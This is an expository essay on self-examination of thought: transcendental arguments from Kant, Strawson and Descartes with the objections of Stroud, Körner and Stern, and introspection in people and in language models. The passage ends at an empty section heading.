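# Self-examination of thought: arguments to its necessary presuppositions, and introspection as evidence in people and language models

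## Two ways of examining one's own thought

A woman who cannot find her keys thinks, "My keys must be somewhere in this room." She can examine that judgement in two ways. One is to ask what she takes for granted in making it. To answer, she has to argue from the judgement to whatever it depends on, and how the judgement felt makes no difference to the argument. The other is to ask what went through her mind as she made it. For that she has to introspect, which means attending to her own mental life and reporting what she finds.

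Immanuel Kant turned the argument from thought to its conditions into a philosophical method in the 1780s, and philosophers still disagree about how much it can prove. Introspection was a central method of experimental psychology in the late nineteenth century. By the 1910s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) recounts, behaviourists had attacked it, and it has since made a partial comeback. More recently, researchers have begun asking language models about their own states. A difficulty in all of this work is that the thinker is examining herself, and it is often unclear what would show that she was wrong.

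### Presuppositions, causes and habits

The woman's choice of words shows some of what she takes for granted. By saying "my keys", she treats it as settled that she has keys. Linguists and philosophers of language call it presupposition when speakers mark some information as taken for granted, apart from the main content of what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists definite expressions among the standard triggers. Denying the sentence does not remove the presupposition, since someone who says "My keys are not in this room" still takes the keys for granted. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) gives the example "Kepler died in misery". On the account named after P. F. Strawson, this statement is neither true nor false if Kepler never existed.

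Other things she takes for granted have little to do with wording. She is looking for keys she cannot see, so she assumes that they go on existing while nobody looks at them. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) thought of presuppositions as whatever allows a question to arise. In his example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), nobody can ask "What is that thing for?" without presupposing that it is for something. Collingwood called some presuppositions relative, because later inquiry could overturn them. A doctor who prescribes aspirin presupposes that it will make the patient sweat, and research might prove her wrong. He called others absolute. The doctor also presupposes that there are causes, meaning things people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else, and she could not practise medicine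 without presupposing this. The woman's assumption that nobody has carried her keys off is relative, since she can ask around. Her assumption that things last while unseen looks more like an absolute one, because searching the room would not test it.

A presupposition is something that must hold, or that a thinker must accept, for a given thought, judgement or practice to be possible. Philosophers disagree about whether presuppositions can be true or are only accepted. Collingwood held that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, and that they affect thought simply because people presuppose them. Kant and many of his successors wanted to show that some unavoidable presuppositions are also true.

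The definition relies on the idea of a necessary condition, where X is a necessary condition of Y if Y cannot hold unless X does. X need not be enough for Y. The keys must exist to be in the room, for example, but they could exist and be somewhere else. Many necessary conditions are not presuppositions. The woman would not have judged where her keys were without oxygen reaching her brain, but she takes nothing about oxygen for granted in making that judgment. Oxygen is one of the causes of her thought, like the empty hook by the door that set her searching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* has a similar example: human experience may depend on light and sound travelling at particular wavelengths, but that is a fact about nature, and the laws of nature might have been different. A condition of thought in the philosophical sense is supposed to hold whatever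 the laws of nature are.

Habits are different again, because she could lose a habit and still make the same judgement. For example, she may think of this room first because she usually drops her keys on the desk. David Hume explained our belief in lasting objects in roughly this way, as a product of habit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, he held that we receive a series of similar impressions, and our imagination tends to treat them as one continuing thing. Kant made the stronger claim that without lasting objects we could not even judge the order of our own mental states.

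One way to tell these apart is to imagine each one gone. Without the empty hook, something else might have led her to the same judgement; without the habit, she would have reached it more slowly; and without a genuine condition of thought, there would be no such judgement to make. But a deep enough habit may feel exactly like a condition, so if she cannot imagine thinking otherwise, the reason could be the nature of thought or only the limits of her imagination.

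### The form of a transcendental argument

A transcendental argument starts from an accepted fact about thought or experience and concludes that some necessary condition of that fact holds. Its bare form is short:

1. Y is so.
2. Y is possible only if X.
3. So X.

The argument is valid, because if Y is true then Y is possible, and X follows. Philosophers who use this form choose a Y that their opponents will accept, usually a fact about one's own mental life, such as that one has experiences or makes judgements. So the argument's success depends mainly on premise 2, that Y is possible only if X is true.

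Such arguments vary in strength, as two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" fits the pattern: I think; in order to think "I think", it is necessary to exist; so I exist. The second premise is hard to resist, because anyone who thinks "I do not exist" refutes herself by thinking it. The other example goes back to Epicurus: I can rationally assent to the proposition that there is no free choice; I could not rationally assent to anything if there were no free choice; so there is free choice. An obvious reply is that perhaps a person can have no choice but to accept a conclusion and also have good reasons for accepting it. Epicurus needs these two to exclude each other, and the form of the argument does not establish that they do.

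It is also unclear how anyone could know such a premise. If it rested on observation, the argument would beg the question against a sceptic who doubts observation. If it were true merely because of what its words mean, it would be unlikely to yield a substantial conclusion about the world. So its defenders usually claim that it is substantial and that they know it without relying on experience, which Kant called "synthetic a priori" knowledge. Critics reply that the supposed faculty behind this knowledge is at least as doubtful as ordinary perception.

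Barry Stroud raised a different doubt in 1968, which applies to the missing keys. Even if the woman could not search for them without believing that things last while unseen, it does not follow that things do last, because her belief may be enough to make the search possible. An argument about what she must believe is therefore easier to defend than one about how the world must be, though it also proves less.

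### What counts as introspection

She can do all of this reasoning without remembering anything about the moment of judging. To say what went through her mind, she needs a different kind of judgement, an introspective one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introspection, as philosophers now use the term, must meet at least three conditions: it yields judgements about mental states or processes, and not directly about anything outside the mind; those judgements are about the thinker's own mind only; and they concern what is going on now or was going on just before.

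"The desk is a mess" fails the condition about the mental. "I was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk" fails the condition about time, although she might introspect that she has a vivid memory of doing so. The restriction to her own mind applies to the process as well as the subject matter. Someone who sees her own scowl in a mirror and concludes that she is angry has learned something about her own present state, but in the same way she might learn that a stranger is angry, so she has not introspected. A judgement is introspective partly because the thinker reached it by a route that nobody else could take to the same fact.

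Many philosophers would add that introspection must be direct, that it must take some effort, or that it must detect a state that already existed. The last requirement excludes some cases. If the woman says silently to herself, "I am now saying the word 'keys' to myself", she is right, and she knows it in a way nobody else could. But she made the sentence true by saying it, and philosophers disagree about whether to call that introspection.

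A self-report is anything a person or a model says about its own states, whether or not it comes from introspection. "I was picturing the desk" is a self-report. The woman may have introspected the picture, or just said what people usually say when they have lost their keys.

### How wrong a thinker can be about herself

Most philosophers accept that people have privileged access to their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two claims covered by this phrase: that self-knowledge is especially secure, and that people sometimes gain it by a method only they can use. One could be true without the other. A person's private method might be unreliable, and an observer who had watched her closely for years might judge her thoughts more accurately than she does.

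Philosophers have also made stronger claims, using terms that are easy to confuse. A judgement about one's own mental state is *infallible* if it cannot be false when one makes it. "I am thinking of a pink elephant" is a good candidate, since thinking it involves thinking of a pink elephant. A judgement is *indubitable* if the person who makes it cannot doubt it. Descartes's example was "I think", which a person confirms by doubting it. A judgement is *incorrigible* if nobody else could show it to be false. If someone considers carefully whether she is in severe pain and concludes that she is, defenders of incorrigibility such as Richard Rorty would say that neither her calm behaviour nor an unremarkable brain scan could entitle anyone to overrule her.

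Self-knowledge that is *merely privileged* has no such guarantee, although the thinker is still better placed than anyone else to know her own mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the example "I intend to go to the faculty meeting this afternoon". Nobody would ask the speaker for evidence before believing this, but she could be wrong, and a colleague who has watched her find excuses to miss such meetings might persuade her that she is.

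These are separate properties. Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose interrogators press a hot iron briefly against his back nineteen times and then, without telling him, use an ice cube. Churchland suggested that the spy would at first think he was in pain. If so, introspective judgements are fallible even about sensations. It doesn't follow that anyone could correct the spy, because the interrogators know what touched his back but have no comparable check on what he felt. Some of the older literature defines these terms differently. David Armstrong, for example, used "incorrigible" and "indubitable" interchangeably to mean infallible in the sense used here.

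Not every mistake about oneself counts against introspection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. Her mistaken belief came from the therapist and not from introspection, so a defender of infallible introspection can set the case aside. Few philosophers now defend infallibility in general, even for beliefs formed by introspection. The more common view is that self-knowledge is more secure than perception of the outside world but not certain.

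### Four things to report on

How secure a report is also depends on what it is about. If someone questions the woman during her search, she might report a *current experience*, such as a flash of worry or a mental picture of the desk. She might report an *attitude*, such as her belief that the keys are here or her desire to leave. She might give the *cause of a choice*, explaining why she looked under the newspaper before she tried her coat. Or she might try to describe an *underlying process*, such as how her memory produced the thought of the desk.

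Attitudes are different, because the woman may not need to look inward to know them. Gareth Evans pointed out that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same evidence as someone asked whether there will be one. Similarly, when somebody asks the woman whether she believes her keys are in the room, she thinks about the keys.

People easily confuse the cause of a choice with the process behind it. The cause is whatever made the difference, such as one newspaper being nearer than the others. The process is how it made a difference. Philosophers generally accept that introspection cannot reach some mental processes, including the early stages of vision and the detection of speech sounds. Whether it can reach causes is harder to say, because people state them readily and confidently, yet experiments since the 1970s suggest that they are often mistaken. The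 psychologists who ran the best-known of those experiments nevertheless thought that people could know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty. There is no reason to assume that a single ability lies behind reports of causes, processes, attitudes and sensations, so someone who reports her headache accurately may still be wrong about why she bought a coat.

### Language models and their self-reports

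A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal settings until it predicts that writing well, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The program is a neural network made up of layers. As it processes an input, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layers before. Researchers can record these activations and change them. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer and may not match the computation that led to it. Because human writing is full of people describing their feelings and explaining their choices, a model trained on it can produce "I was picturing the desk" at a suitable moment whether or not anything in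 it detects its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this kind of training text a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent.

Fluent self-reports are therefore weak evidence of introspection, and even accurate ones can be produced without it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct (a transformer is a type of neural network), but the model may produce it only because its developers trained it to, without examining its own structure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether models have any access to their own states that an observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks, as philosophers have long asked about people, and finds the results so far mixed.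 Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection has to require such access. If a second program that sees only the input predicts the right answers as well as the model does, the model's success is no evidence that it consulted its own activations.

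## Does inner experience require an external world? Kant, Strawson and Stroud

Suppose the woman looking for her keys reports that she felt a flash of worry and then pictured the desk. Even a sceptic who doubts that the desk exists would probably accept that her mental states occurred in that order. Kant thought that accepting this undermined the sceptic's doubt. He argued that nobody could be aware of the order of their own mental states without also perceiving lasting things outside their mind.

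### Kant's Refutation of Idealism

Kant's *Refutation of Idealism*, a short passage added to the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), answers Descartes. By "idealism" Kant meant the view that objects in space do not exist, or that nobody can prove that they do. He read Descartes as taking the more cautious position that only "I am" is beyond doubt and that we have to infer everything outside us from our inner experience. Kant considered this position reasonable until somebody produced a proof, and he agreed that the inference was weak, because whatever causes our experiences might lie in ourselves. But he also called it a scandal of philosophy that people had to take the existence of outer things on faith. He set out to reverse Descartes's order by arguing that inner experience depends on outer experience.

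The proof takes up one paragraph, and its steps are roughly these:

1. I am aware of my own mental states as having an order in time.
2. To be aware of such an order, I must perceive something that lasts.
3. This lasting thing cannot be anything in me.
4. So I can perceive it only if there is an actual thing outside me; a mere representation of such a thing is not enough.
5. So my awareness of my own states in time brings with it an awareness of things outside me.

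The first step claims more than "I am". Kant accepted that "I am" can accompany every thought, but he regarded it as a bare thought with no place in time, whereas the worry and the picture of the desk come one after the other. To know which came first, the woman has to rely on memory, so a sceptic who distrusts memory can reject the first step. Most sceptics about the external world do not distrust memory in this way. Descartes, on Kant's reading, never doubted inner experience, so the argument may work against him even if it does not work against every sceptic.

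Kant thought that awareness of order requires something that lasts, because each mental state is gone when the next arrives. If nothing she perceived continued from the worry to the picture, she would have nothing against which to place one after the other. His own example is the sun, whose movement we notice in relation to objects on the earth. A sceptic could answer that she knows the order from memory, since a remembered worry comes to mind as something past, or that she works it out from regular patterns in her experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a Kantian reply to the suggestion about patterns, that nobody can recognise a pattern in her experiences unless she is already aware of their order. It is less clear what Kant should say about memory. He states the requirement for something lasting in a single sentence, and it is probably the least obvious premise in the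 argument.

Kant denies that the lasting thing could be in her own mind. Hume had already argued that nobody who looks inward finds a permanent self, only passing perceptions, and Kant agreed that the "I" of "I think" offers nothing lasting to observe. Her representations, Kant's word for ideas, images and sensations, change all the time, so she needs something else to measure their changes against. Kant was dissatisfied with his wording of this step and published a replacement sentence in the preface. A follower of Descartes could still reply that the self lasts whether or not anyone observes it. Kant's best answer is that an unobserved self cannot help her order her experiences. The argument then depends on the earlier claim that she must *perceive* something lasting, and it will not persuade a sceptic who thinks it is enough for something to last.

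Kant argues for something outside the mind only in the fourth step. He reasoned that a representation of a lasting thing is itself a passing state, so it cannot be the lasting thing a person needs to order her experiences. But a passing state can represent something as lasting. A dream of a mountain might last seconds, yet the dreamer takes the mountain to have stood for ages. If the person can order her experiences against a mountain that she only seems to see, no mountain has to exist. Kant anticipated something like this objection. In a footnote, he says that we could not even imagine a thing as external unless we had an outer sense, meaning a capacity to receive impressions rather than make them up. A sceptic will ask how Kant can tell that anything outside has ever affected this sense.

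Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that inner experience in general requires outer experience in general. Kant accepted that in dreams and delusions people represent things that are not there, but he thought that imagination could only reproduce what earlier outer perceptions had supplied. To decide whether a particular experience is genuine, people have to check how well it fits with the rest of their experience. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the woman is dreaming of her desk.

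### Strawson's objectivity argument

Elsewhere in the *Critique*, Kant relied on a theory of how the mind works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* describes how he explained a person's awareness of herself as a single subject. He appealed to a process that he called synthesis, in which the mind combines many representations into one by means of basic concepts such as causality. P. F. Strawson thought that an argument from self-consciousness to objects could do without any such process. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), his book on Kant, he argued only about what a self-conscious person must be able to think. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's outline, his "objectivity argument" goes roughly as follows:

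1. To be self-conscious is to be able to ascribe various experiences to oneself, while being conscious of the unity of whatever one ascribes them to.
2. Nobody can regard an experience as her own unless she can recognise it as an experience.
3. This is possible only if one's experience leaves room for a distinction between how things are and how one experiences them as being.
4. Only experience of objects that do not depend on oneself can leave room for that distinction.
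5. So there are objects that do not depend on oneself.

A follower of Hume might reject the opening description of self-consciousness and say that there is only a series of experiences, with nothing further that owns them. But she would then find it hard to state the usual sceptical worry, "my experiences may be misleading me", because anyone who says this ascribes experiences to herself. The second premise is hard to deny.

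Headaches may be a counterexample to the third. A person can recognise a headache as her own experience, yet many philosophers would say that if she seems to have a headache, she has one. Strawson can reply that he is talking about her experience as a whole. If nothing in it could differ from how it seemed, she would have no reason to think of any of it as *experience* rather than simply as what there is.

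The fourth premise is more doubtful. In a long and orderly dream, the woman might take a coat for an intruder, walk up to it and see that it is a coat. She has distinguished how things seemed from how they were, although neither the coat nor the intruder exists. Strawson's phrase "experience of objects" can mean either experience of real objects or experience that only seems to be of objects. He needs the first meaning for his conclusion, but the distinction between "is" and "seems" appears to require only the second.

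Strawson avoided Kant's psychology, since his argument contains no claim about how the mind processes anything. But every premise except the fourth is about what a person must be able to think or distinguish, so it is not surprising if the conclusion is also about what she must think.

### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud published his objection in a 1968 article, "Transcendental Arguments". One of his targets was Strawson's earlier book *Individuals* (1959). Strawson had argued there that we think of the world as containing particular things in one system of space and time. To think this way, we must sometimes be able to identify a thing as one we came across before, and he held that this requires things to go on existing while nobody perceives them. Strawson accused the sceptic of pretending to accept this way of thinking while quietly rejecting one of the conditions for using it.

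Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, explains that for such an argument to succeed, its defender has to find propositions in what Stroud called the privileged class, which must be true if there is to be any language at all. Nobody could truthfully deny one of these propositions, because if it were false there would be no language to deny it in. But Stroud said that for any proposition S put forward as a member, the sceptic can always plausibly insist that language requires only that we believe S, or that it looks for all the world as if S were true, even if S is in fact false. The sceptic can reply in the same way to an argument that starts from experience or self-consciousness instead of language.

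The defender has now shown that we must believe S, but still needs to show that S is true. The sceptic never disputed that we believe in outer things. Stroud thought that only verificationism or idealism could justify the step from "we must believe S" to S, and that either would make the transcendental argument unnecessary.

Verificationism is the doctrine that a sentence has meaning only if we can determine whether it is true. Strawson relied on a similar principle, his "principle of significance", on which we can use a concept meaningfully only if we relate it to the conditions in experience for applying it. If this is right, the sceptic's question "Are there any objects outside us?" is meaningful only if experience can settle it. A defender of the external world would then only need to show that the question makes sense, which the sceptic already assumes in asking it. She would not have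 to mention self-consciousness or the order of mental states. Stroud also thought the principle implausible in itself.

Idealism closes the gap between how things must appear to us and how they are by making the second depend on the first. Many scholars think Kant closed it this way. He held that objects in space are appearances, and that we know nothing about things as they are in themselves. An idealist of this kind can move from "we must experience lasting things" to "there are lasting things", because she thinks an outer thing is nothing more than its place in our experience. But then ordinary experience would already have been enough to answer Descartes. The sceptic may also feel that she has won, because she feared that we know only our own representations.

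Critics soon applied the objection to both arguments. They said Kant shows at most that we have experience that seems to be of things outside us in space. The woman must treat something as lasting to place the picture of the desk after the worry, but this could be a desk she only seems to see. They said Strawson shows at most that she must distinguish how things are from how they seem, and so must believe that some things exist without her experiencing them. The sceptic can accept this and still ask whether the belief is true.

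Later attempts met the same difficulty. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and supply with experiences by computer. He argued that nobody who thinks "I am a brain in a vat" can be right. He assumed that a word can refer to a kind of thing only if the speaker has had some causal contact with it, or with things in terms of which she could describe it. The brain has never come across a vat, so its word "vat" refers to whatever in the computer produces its images of vats. It is not inside one of those, so its thought is false. The sceptic can reject this theory of reference. If she accepts it, she has already accepted that thoughts depend on the world for their meaning, and the theory itself is the reply to her doubt. Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have thoughts without other thinkers with whom to share a world. His critics replied that sufficiently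 convincing robots could take the place of those thinkers.

### Are links within thought easier to establish?

Stroud's objection fails against "I think, therefore I am", because anyone who believes that she exists must be right. Stroud accepted such cases and confined his objection to conclusions about "non-psychological" facts, such as the existence of things in space. To get from our thinking to facts of that kind, we would have to cross what he called a "bridge of necessity", and he wanted an explanation of how we could do this.

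Stroud did accept necessary links between one way of thinking and another. In *Kantian argument, conceptual capacities, and invulnerability*, Stroud (1994) credited Kant with showing that we can think certain kinds of thought only if we can think certain others. He also defended links of his own, for example that anyone who thinks of the world as containing subjects of experience that might not have existed must also think of it as containing independent objects that might not have existed.

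Quassim Cassam and Hans-Johann Glock both asked why these links should be any easier to establish. If we can know that one thought is impossible without another, it is not obvious why we could never know that a thought is impossible without a certain kind of world. Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments: A Plea for Modesty*, considers the natural reply that people know their own minds better than they know the world. He grants that "I am in pain" may be especially secure. But the claim that one kind of experience depends on another is a judgement about what is possible. Nobody finds it by introspection, and being about minds does not make it especially secure. Stern seems right, because Stroud's preferred premises and Kant's are both products of argument, and a person could not confirm either by attending more closely to her own mind.

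Cassam also suggested that a defender could insist that experience requires physical objects to exist, not just belief in them. The argument would then need no further step from belief to the world. Other philosophers have compared this kind of reasoning to what we can infer from breathing. Once we know how our lungs work, we know something about what the air must be like, and nobody concludes that our lungs determine the nature of air. So a fact about us can have a necessary condition that lies outside us. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only an idealist could draw conclusions about the world from facts about us. It is less effective against a sceptic, because we learned about lungs and air by observation, which she distrusts.

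Schüz argues that Stroud needs a general reason why belief can always take the place of truth, because he claimed that his objection works against every argument of this kind. Stroud's reason was that something's being so does not follow from our believing it. Schüz replies that no careful defender says it does. The defender infers S from the fact that thought or experience is possible, together with a premise about what makes it possible. If she says that only the truth of S would be enough, and Stroud says that S might still be false, then so far each has only an intuition about what is possible. Schüz also thinks that appealing to the independence of the world would not help Stroud. He would have to know in advance that no fact about an independent world could be a condition of thought, and that would itself be knowledge about the world without observation.

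These replies show that Stroud did not prove the project hopeless, but they don't supply the proof that Kant promised. Anyone trying to prove that there are outer things has to establish every premise, while the sceptic only has to find one that hasn't been established. Schüz defends a narrower class of truths and does not claim to refute scepticism about the external world. On his account, these truths help to define what we mean by objectivity, much as the standard metre bar in Paris helped to define what counted as a metre.

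### How would anyone know what is necessary?

Stern has a different reason for doubting that a transcendental argument could refute the sceptic. The sceptic usually doubts the external world because perception sometimes goes wrong, and because everything she perceives is compatible with her being a brain in a vat. The main premise of a transcendental argument is that one thing is impossible without another. To judge that, we presumably try to imagine or conceive of the one without the other and find that we can't. This method can also go wrong, so a sceptic who distrusts perception has no obvious reason to trust her sense of what is conceivable.

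Thomas Grundmann and Catrin Misselhorn (2003) argue that the sceptic also relies on intuitions about possibility, because she needs us to accept that a brain in a vat is possible, and so she cannot dismiss them. Stern replies that the sceptic has no position of her own to protect, so she can use such intuitions when they help her and question them when they do not. Grundmann and Misselhorn also say that the mere chance of error is not enough to overturn an intuition, and that the sceptic must produce evidence against it. Stern agrees but thinks this makes the transcendental argument pointless, since we could say the same about perception. We have no evidence that laboratories are keeping brains in vats, so if we may trust a fallible intuition until we have a reason not to, we may trust our eyes on the same terms.

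The sceptic may object that we must rule out the vat before we rely on anything we see. Stern answers with an everyday case. He knows that his copy of *War and Peace* is in his study because he remembers putting it there. He might have to check that nobody had stolen it if he had heard of thieves going after Russian novels, but without such news he does not need to. How far this answer satisfies someone depends on whether she thinks philosophical doubts have to meet the standards of everyday ones. Stroud thought they do not, so he could not dismiss scepticism as Stern does.

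Other philosophers have looked for a better account of how we know the crucial premise. Moti Mizrahi argued in 2017 that failing to conceive of something may only reveal a lack of imagination, and he used Kant's Refutation as his main example. Defenders can reply that conceivability is a fallible guide, or that we know such premises by understanding what experience essentially is. Cheng (2024), in *Transcendental Epistemology*, takes the less traditional view that the premise is necessary but known a posteriori, that is, partly through experience. This makes it less mysterious how we could know the premise, but the premise is then of little use against someone who doubts observation.

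### Körner's uniqueness objection

Stephan Körner questioned whether we need the belief at all. He raised the matter in the late 1960s, at about the same time as Stroud, and in 1974 he called arguments of this type hopeless. Kant claims that experience is possible only if we apply concepts such as substance and cause, and Strawson that it is possible only if we apply the concept of an objective order in time. Even if they have shown that these concepts are enough to make experience possible, they still have to show that no other concepts would do, and Körner could not see how anyone might show this. We can compare our conceptual scheme with the alternatives we can think of, but there may be others we cannot imagine.

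Kant claims that the woman needs something lasting in order to judge that her worry came before her picture of the desk. But one can at least try to describe a creature that orders its experiences without lasting things, because each experience arrives with something like a serial number. A Kantian could reply that the numbers would be useless unless the creature already understood that higher ones meant later. That may rule out serial numbers, but Körner's point is that ruling out one alternative, or even ten, does not rule out the rest.

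Körner asks for a great deal, since people often accept that something is impossible without going through every alternative. A mathematician, for example, can prove that there is no largest prime number by deriving a contradiction from the supposition that there is one. But Kant and Strawson did not claim that experience without their concepts would be contradictory in that sense, so they need some other reason for thinking that no alternatives remain. Körner's objection also goes further than Stroud's in one respect. A philosopher who retreats from "there are lasting things" to "we must believe that there are" has answered Stroud but not Körner, who denies that she can know that we must believe it.

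### Retreating to weaker conclusions

Most philosophers who still use transcendental arguments now claim less for them. But *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty* (de Sá Pereira, 2022) calls Strawson's later change of mind a capitulation and defends a reading on which Kant proves that outer things exist.

Stroud himself thought that such an argument could show a belief to be indispensable and "invulnerable". Schüz explains this with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining" may well be true of somebody, but she cannot consistently assert it herself. Suppose that nobody can think without believing that there are lasting things. Anyone who denies that there are such things is thinking, so she must believe in them. She also could not find that everyone else was mistaken about this while she alone was not. This works well against someone who declares that there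 is no external world, or who recommends that we stop believing in one.

It works less well against a sceptic who makes no claims and only asks for a proof. Stroud admitted that invulnerability might not be very reassuring to someone with general doubts, since an invulnerable belief can still be false. Anthony Brueckner questioned whether anyone can stably hold both that she could never find a belief to be false and that it may still be false. If Körner is right, the belief may be indispensable only for thinkers like us, in which case we have discovered a limitation of our own thinking.

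In 1985 Strawson drew more on Hume and Wittgenstein than on Kant. He accepted Stroud's point that a transcendental argument can only show what we must believe, but he no longer thought that the sceptic should be answered with an argument. He held that some beliefs lie so deep in our nature or our thinking that no argument will dislodge them, and that doubts about them are idle. Transcendental arguments, in his view, are useful because they help us see which beliefs these are. This position is less exposed to Körner's objection, because a belief that people cannot give up will withstand doubt even if some other kind of thinker could manage without it. It answers a sceptic who expects us to change our minds, but not one who asks whether our beliefs are true, because a doubt can be idle and still be correct.

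Stern's own proposal, from a 2000 book, is to direct transcendental arguments at a different sceptic. Conclusions about how things must appear will not satisfy a sceptic who demands certainty. But some sceptics demand only fallible justification, and argue that our beliefs fail by our own standards. Such a sceptic might complain that I believe in other minds only because I notice how my own behaviour goes with my thoughts and assume the same of everybody else. Generalising from a single case like this is poor reasoning by anyone's standards. A transcendental argument could answer that I would never have learned to ascribe thoughts even to myself unless other people had appeared to me from the start as having minds. If so, the complaint fails, because I did not get my belief by generalising from my own case.

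Stern treats the external world in the same way. Hume thought that we see things as if they were painted on a flat surface and work out their distance by reasoning, which a sceptic can then attack. But if creatures with our kind of consciousness must experience things as already laid out in three dimensions, there is no such reasoning to attack. Stern thinks he may use a premise about what is necessary here, though not against the brain-in-a-vat argument, because this sceptic claims that our beliefs lack proper support and cannot show that just by pointing out that we might be mistaken. He considers the result worth having because her arguments could actually make people lose confidence in their beliefs. Critics such as Mark Sacks have objected that this approach avoids the harder part of the sceptic's challenge.

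Some recent writers give up the claim of necessity as well. They treat Kant's argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which the existence of lasting things outside us explains how we can put our experiences in order better than any alternative we can think of. The defender then does not have to show that every alternative is impossible, so Körner's objection loses most of its force. But she must list the rival explanations and say what is wrong with each, including the one on which a computer supplies orderly experiences to a brain. She may well have the better case against a sceptic who accepts this way of reasoning in science and in daily life. This is far from what Kant wanted, however, because he had complained that inferences from our experiences to their causes are unreliable and had hoped to prove that we never needed one.

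## What must a thinker know about her own thoughts? Descartes and Burge

Kant and Strawson started from facts about a thinker's mind and tried to reach conclusions about the world outside it. Other philosophers have used similar arguments to reach conclusions about the thinker herself. If the woman looking for her keys has thoughts, perhaps it follows that she exists, or that she knows something about what she thinks. Stroud's objection was about conclusions concerning the outside world, so it threatens these arguments less.

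### "I am, I exist"

In the Second Meditation (1641), Descartes supposes that a powerful deceiver is doing everything possible to mislead him. He may have no body, and there may be no earth or sky. But the deceiver cannot make him nothing while he thinks that he is something. Descartes concludes that "I am, I exist" must be true whenever he says or thinks it. The more famous "I think, therefore I am" comes from his *Discourse on the Method* (1637).

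Descartes told his critics that "I think, therefore I am" does not depend on the premise that whatever thinks exists. The word "therefore" suggests an inference from that premise, which someone who doubts nearly everything would first have to establish. Descartes said that a person instead recognises her own existence by a simple intuition of the mind, and that she learns the general rule from her own case, by noticing that she could not think without existing.

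In *Cogito, ergo sum* (1962), the logician Jaakko Hintikka gave another reason for doubting that the cogito was an inference. In standard logic every name stands for something that exists, so the step from "I think" to "I exist" is valid only because the logic already assumes the conclusion. Without that assumption, the step fails. For example, Hamlet thought many things, but it does not follow that he existed.

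Hintikka looked instead at what happens when someone tries to deny her own existence. "De Gaulle does not exist" is not a contradiction, but it would have been absurd for de Gaulle to say it. "I do not exist" is absurd in the same way whoever says it. Hintikka called such sentences self-defeating because, as *Professor Hintikka on Descartes’ “Cogito”* (1972) explains, the act of uttering one demonstrates that it is false. Descartes needs no audience, since he can try to persuade himself that he does not exist and find that he can't. On this reading, "I think" refers to the act by which he discovers that he exists, and is not a premise. This would explain why he claimed to be certain of existing only while he was thinking.

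Critics have replied that Hintikka's reading makes "I think" unnecessary. If "I do not exist" defeats itself, then so do both "I think, but I do not exist" and "I walk, but I do not exist". Yet Descartes rejected "I walk, therefore I am", because he might only be dreaming that he was walking. Hintikka can answer that thinking is special because to doubt that one is thinking is to think. But then Descartes again knows and relies on "I think", which is most of what the inference reading requires. The two readings may be compatible, since a person could also recognise the conclusion of a valid inference without making the inference.

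Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, thought that Descartes had claimed too much by saying "I". He suggested saying "it thinks", just as German speakers say "it lightens" when lightning flashes. Nobody supposes that an "it" does the flashing. If Lichtenberg is right, Descartes can conclude only that there is thinking. Hintikka's reading does not help Descartes here, because "I do not exist" defeats itself only if thinking requires somebody to do it.

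Bernard Williams replied to Lichtenberg on Descartes's behalf in 1978. If there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is cold, it does not follow that there is a thought that it is raining and cold, because one might be mine and the other yours. Lichtenberg therefore needs a way to say which thoughts belong together, and the obvious way is to say who is thinking them. This is a good reply, but it shows only that thoughts come in groups. A follower of Hume could accept the groups and still deny that a lasting thing has the thoughts. The safest reading of Descartes's "I" is "whatever is thinking this thought", which leaves open what that is and how long it lasts.

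### Being undeniable and being true

Aristotle defended the principle of non-contradiction in a similar way in the fourth book of his *Metaphysics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his defense as a possible forerunner of Kant's arguments. The principle is that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. Aristotle thought that nobody could prove this directly, because any proof would rely on it. So he only asked his opponent to say something with a definite meaning. If the opponent says "man" and means a two-footed animal, he does not mean something that is not a two-footed animal, so he has relied on the principle he wanted to reject. If he won't say anything, there is nobody to argue with, and Aristotle compared such a person to a plant.

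The woman's "I do not exist" fails because it is false whenever she thinks it. Aristotle's opponent has a different problem, which is that he must rely on non-contradiction to mean anything. This doesn't show that the principle is true, since a principle could be false even if everyone had to rely on it. Some modern logicians, such as Graham Priest, accept that a few contradictions are true, including one arising from the sentence "This sentence is false". They seem to mean something definite by this, so perhaps a speaker only has to avoid most contradictions. Aristotle's argument works better against someone who accepts every contradiction.

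Moore's puzzle about rain is another reason for caution, since a sentence nobody can sensibly assert may still be true. So when a person cannot deny something, we have to ask why she cannot before concluding that it is true.

### Judgements that make themselves true

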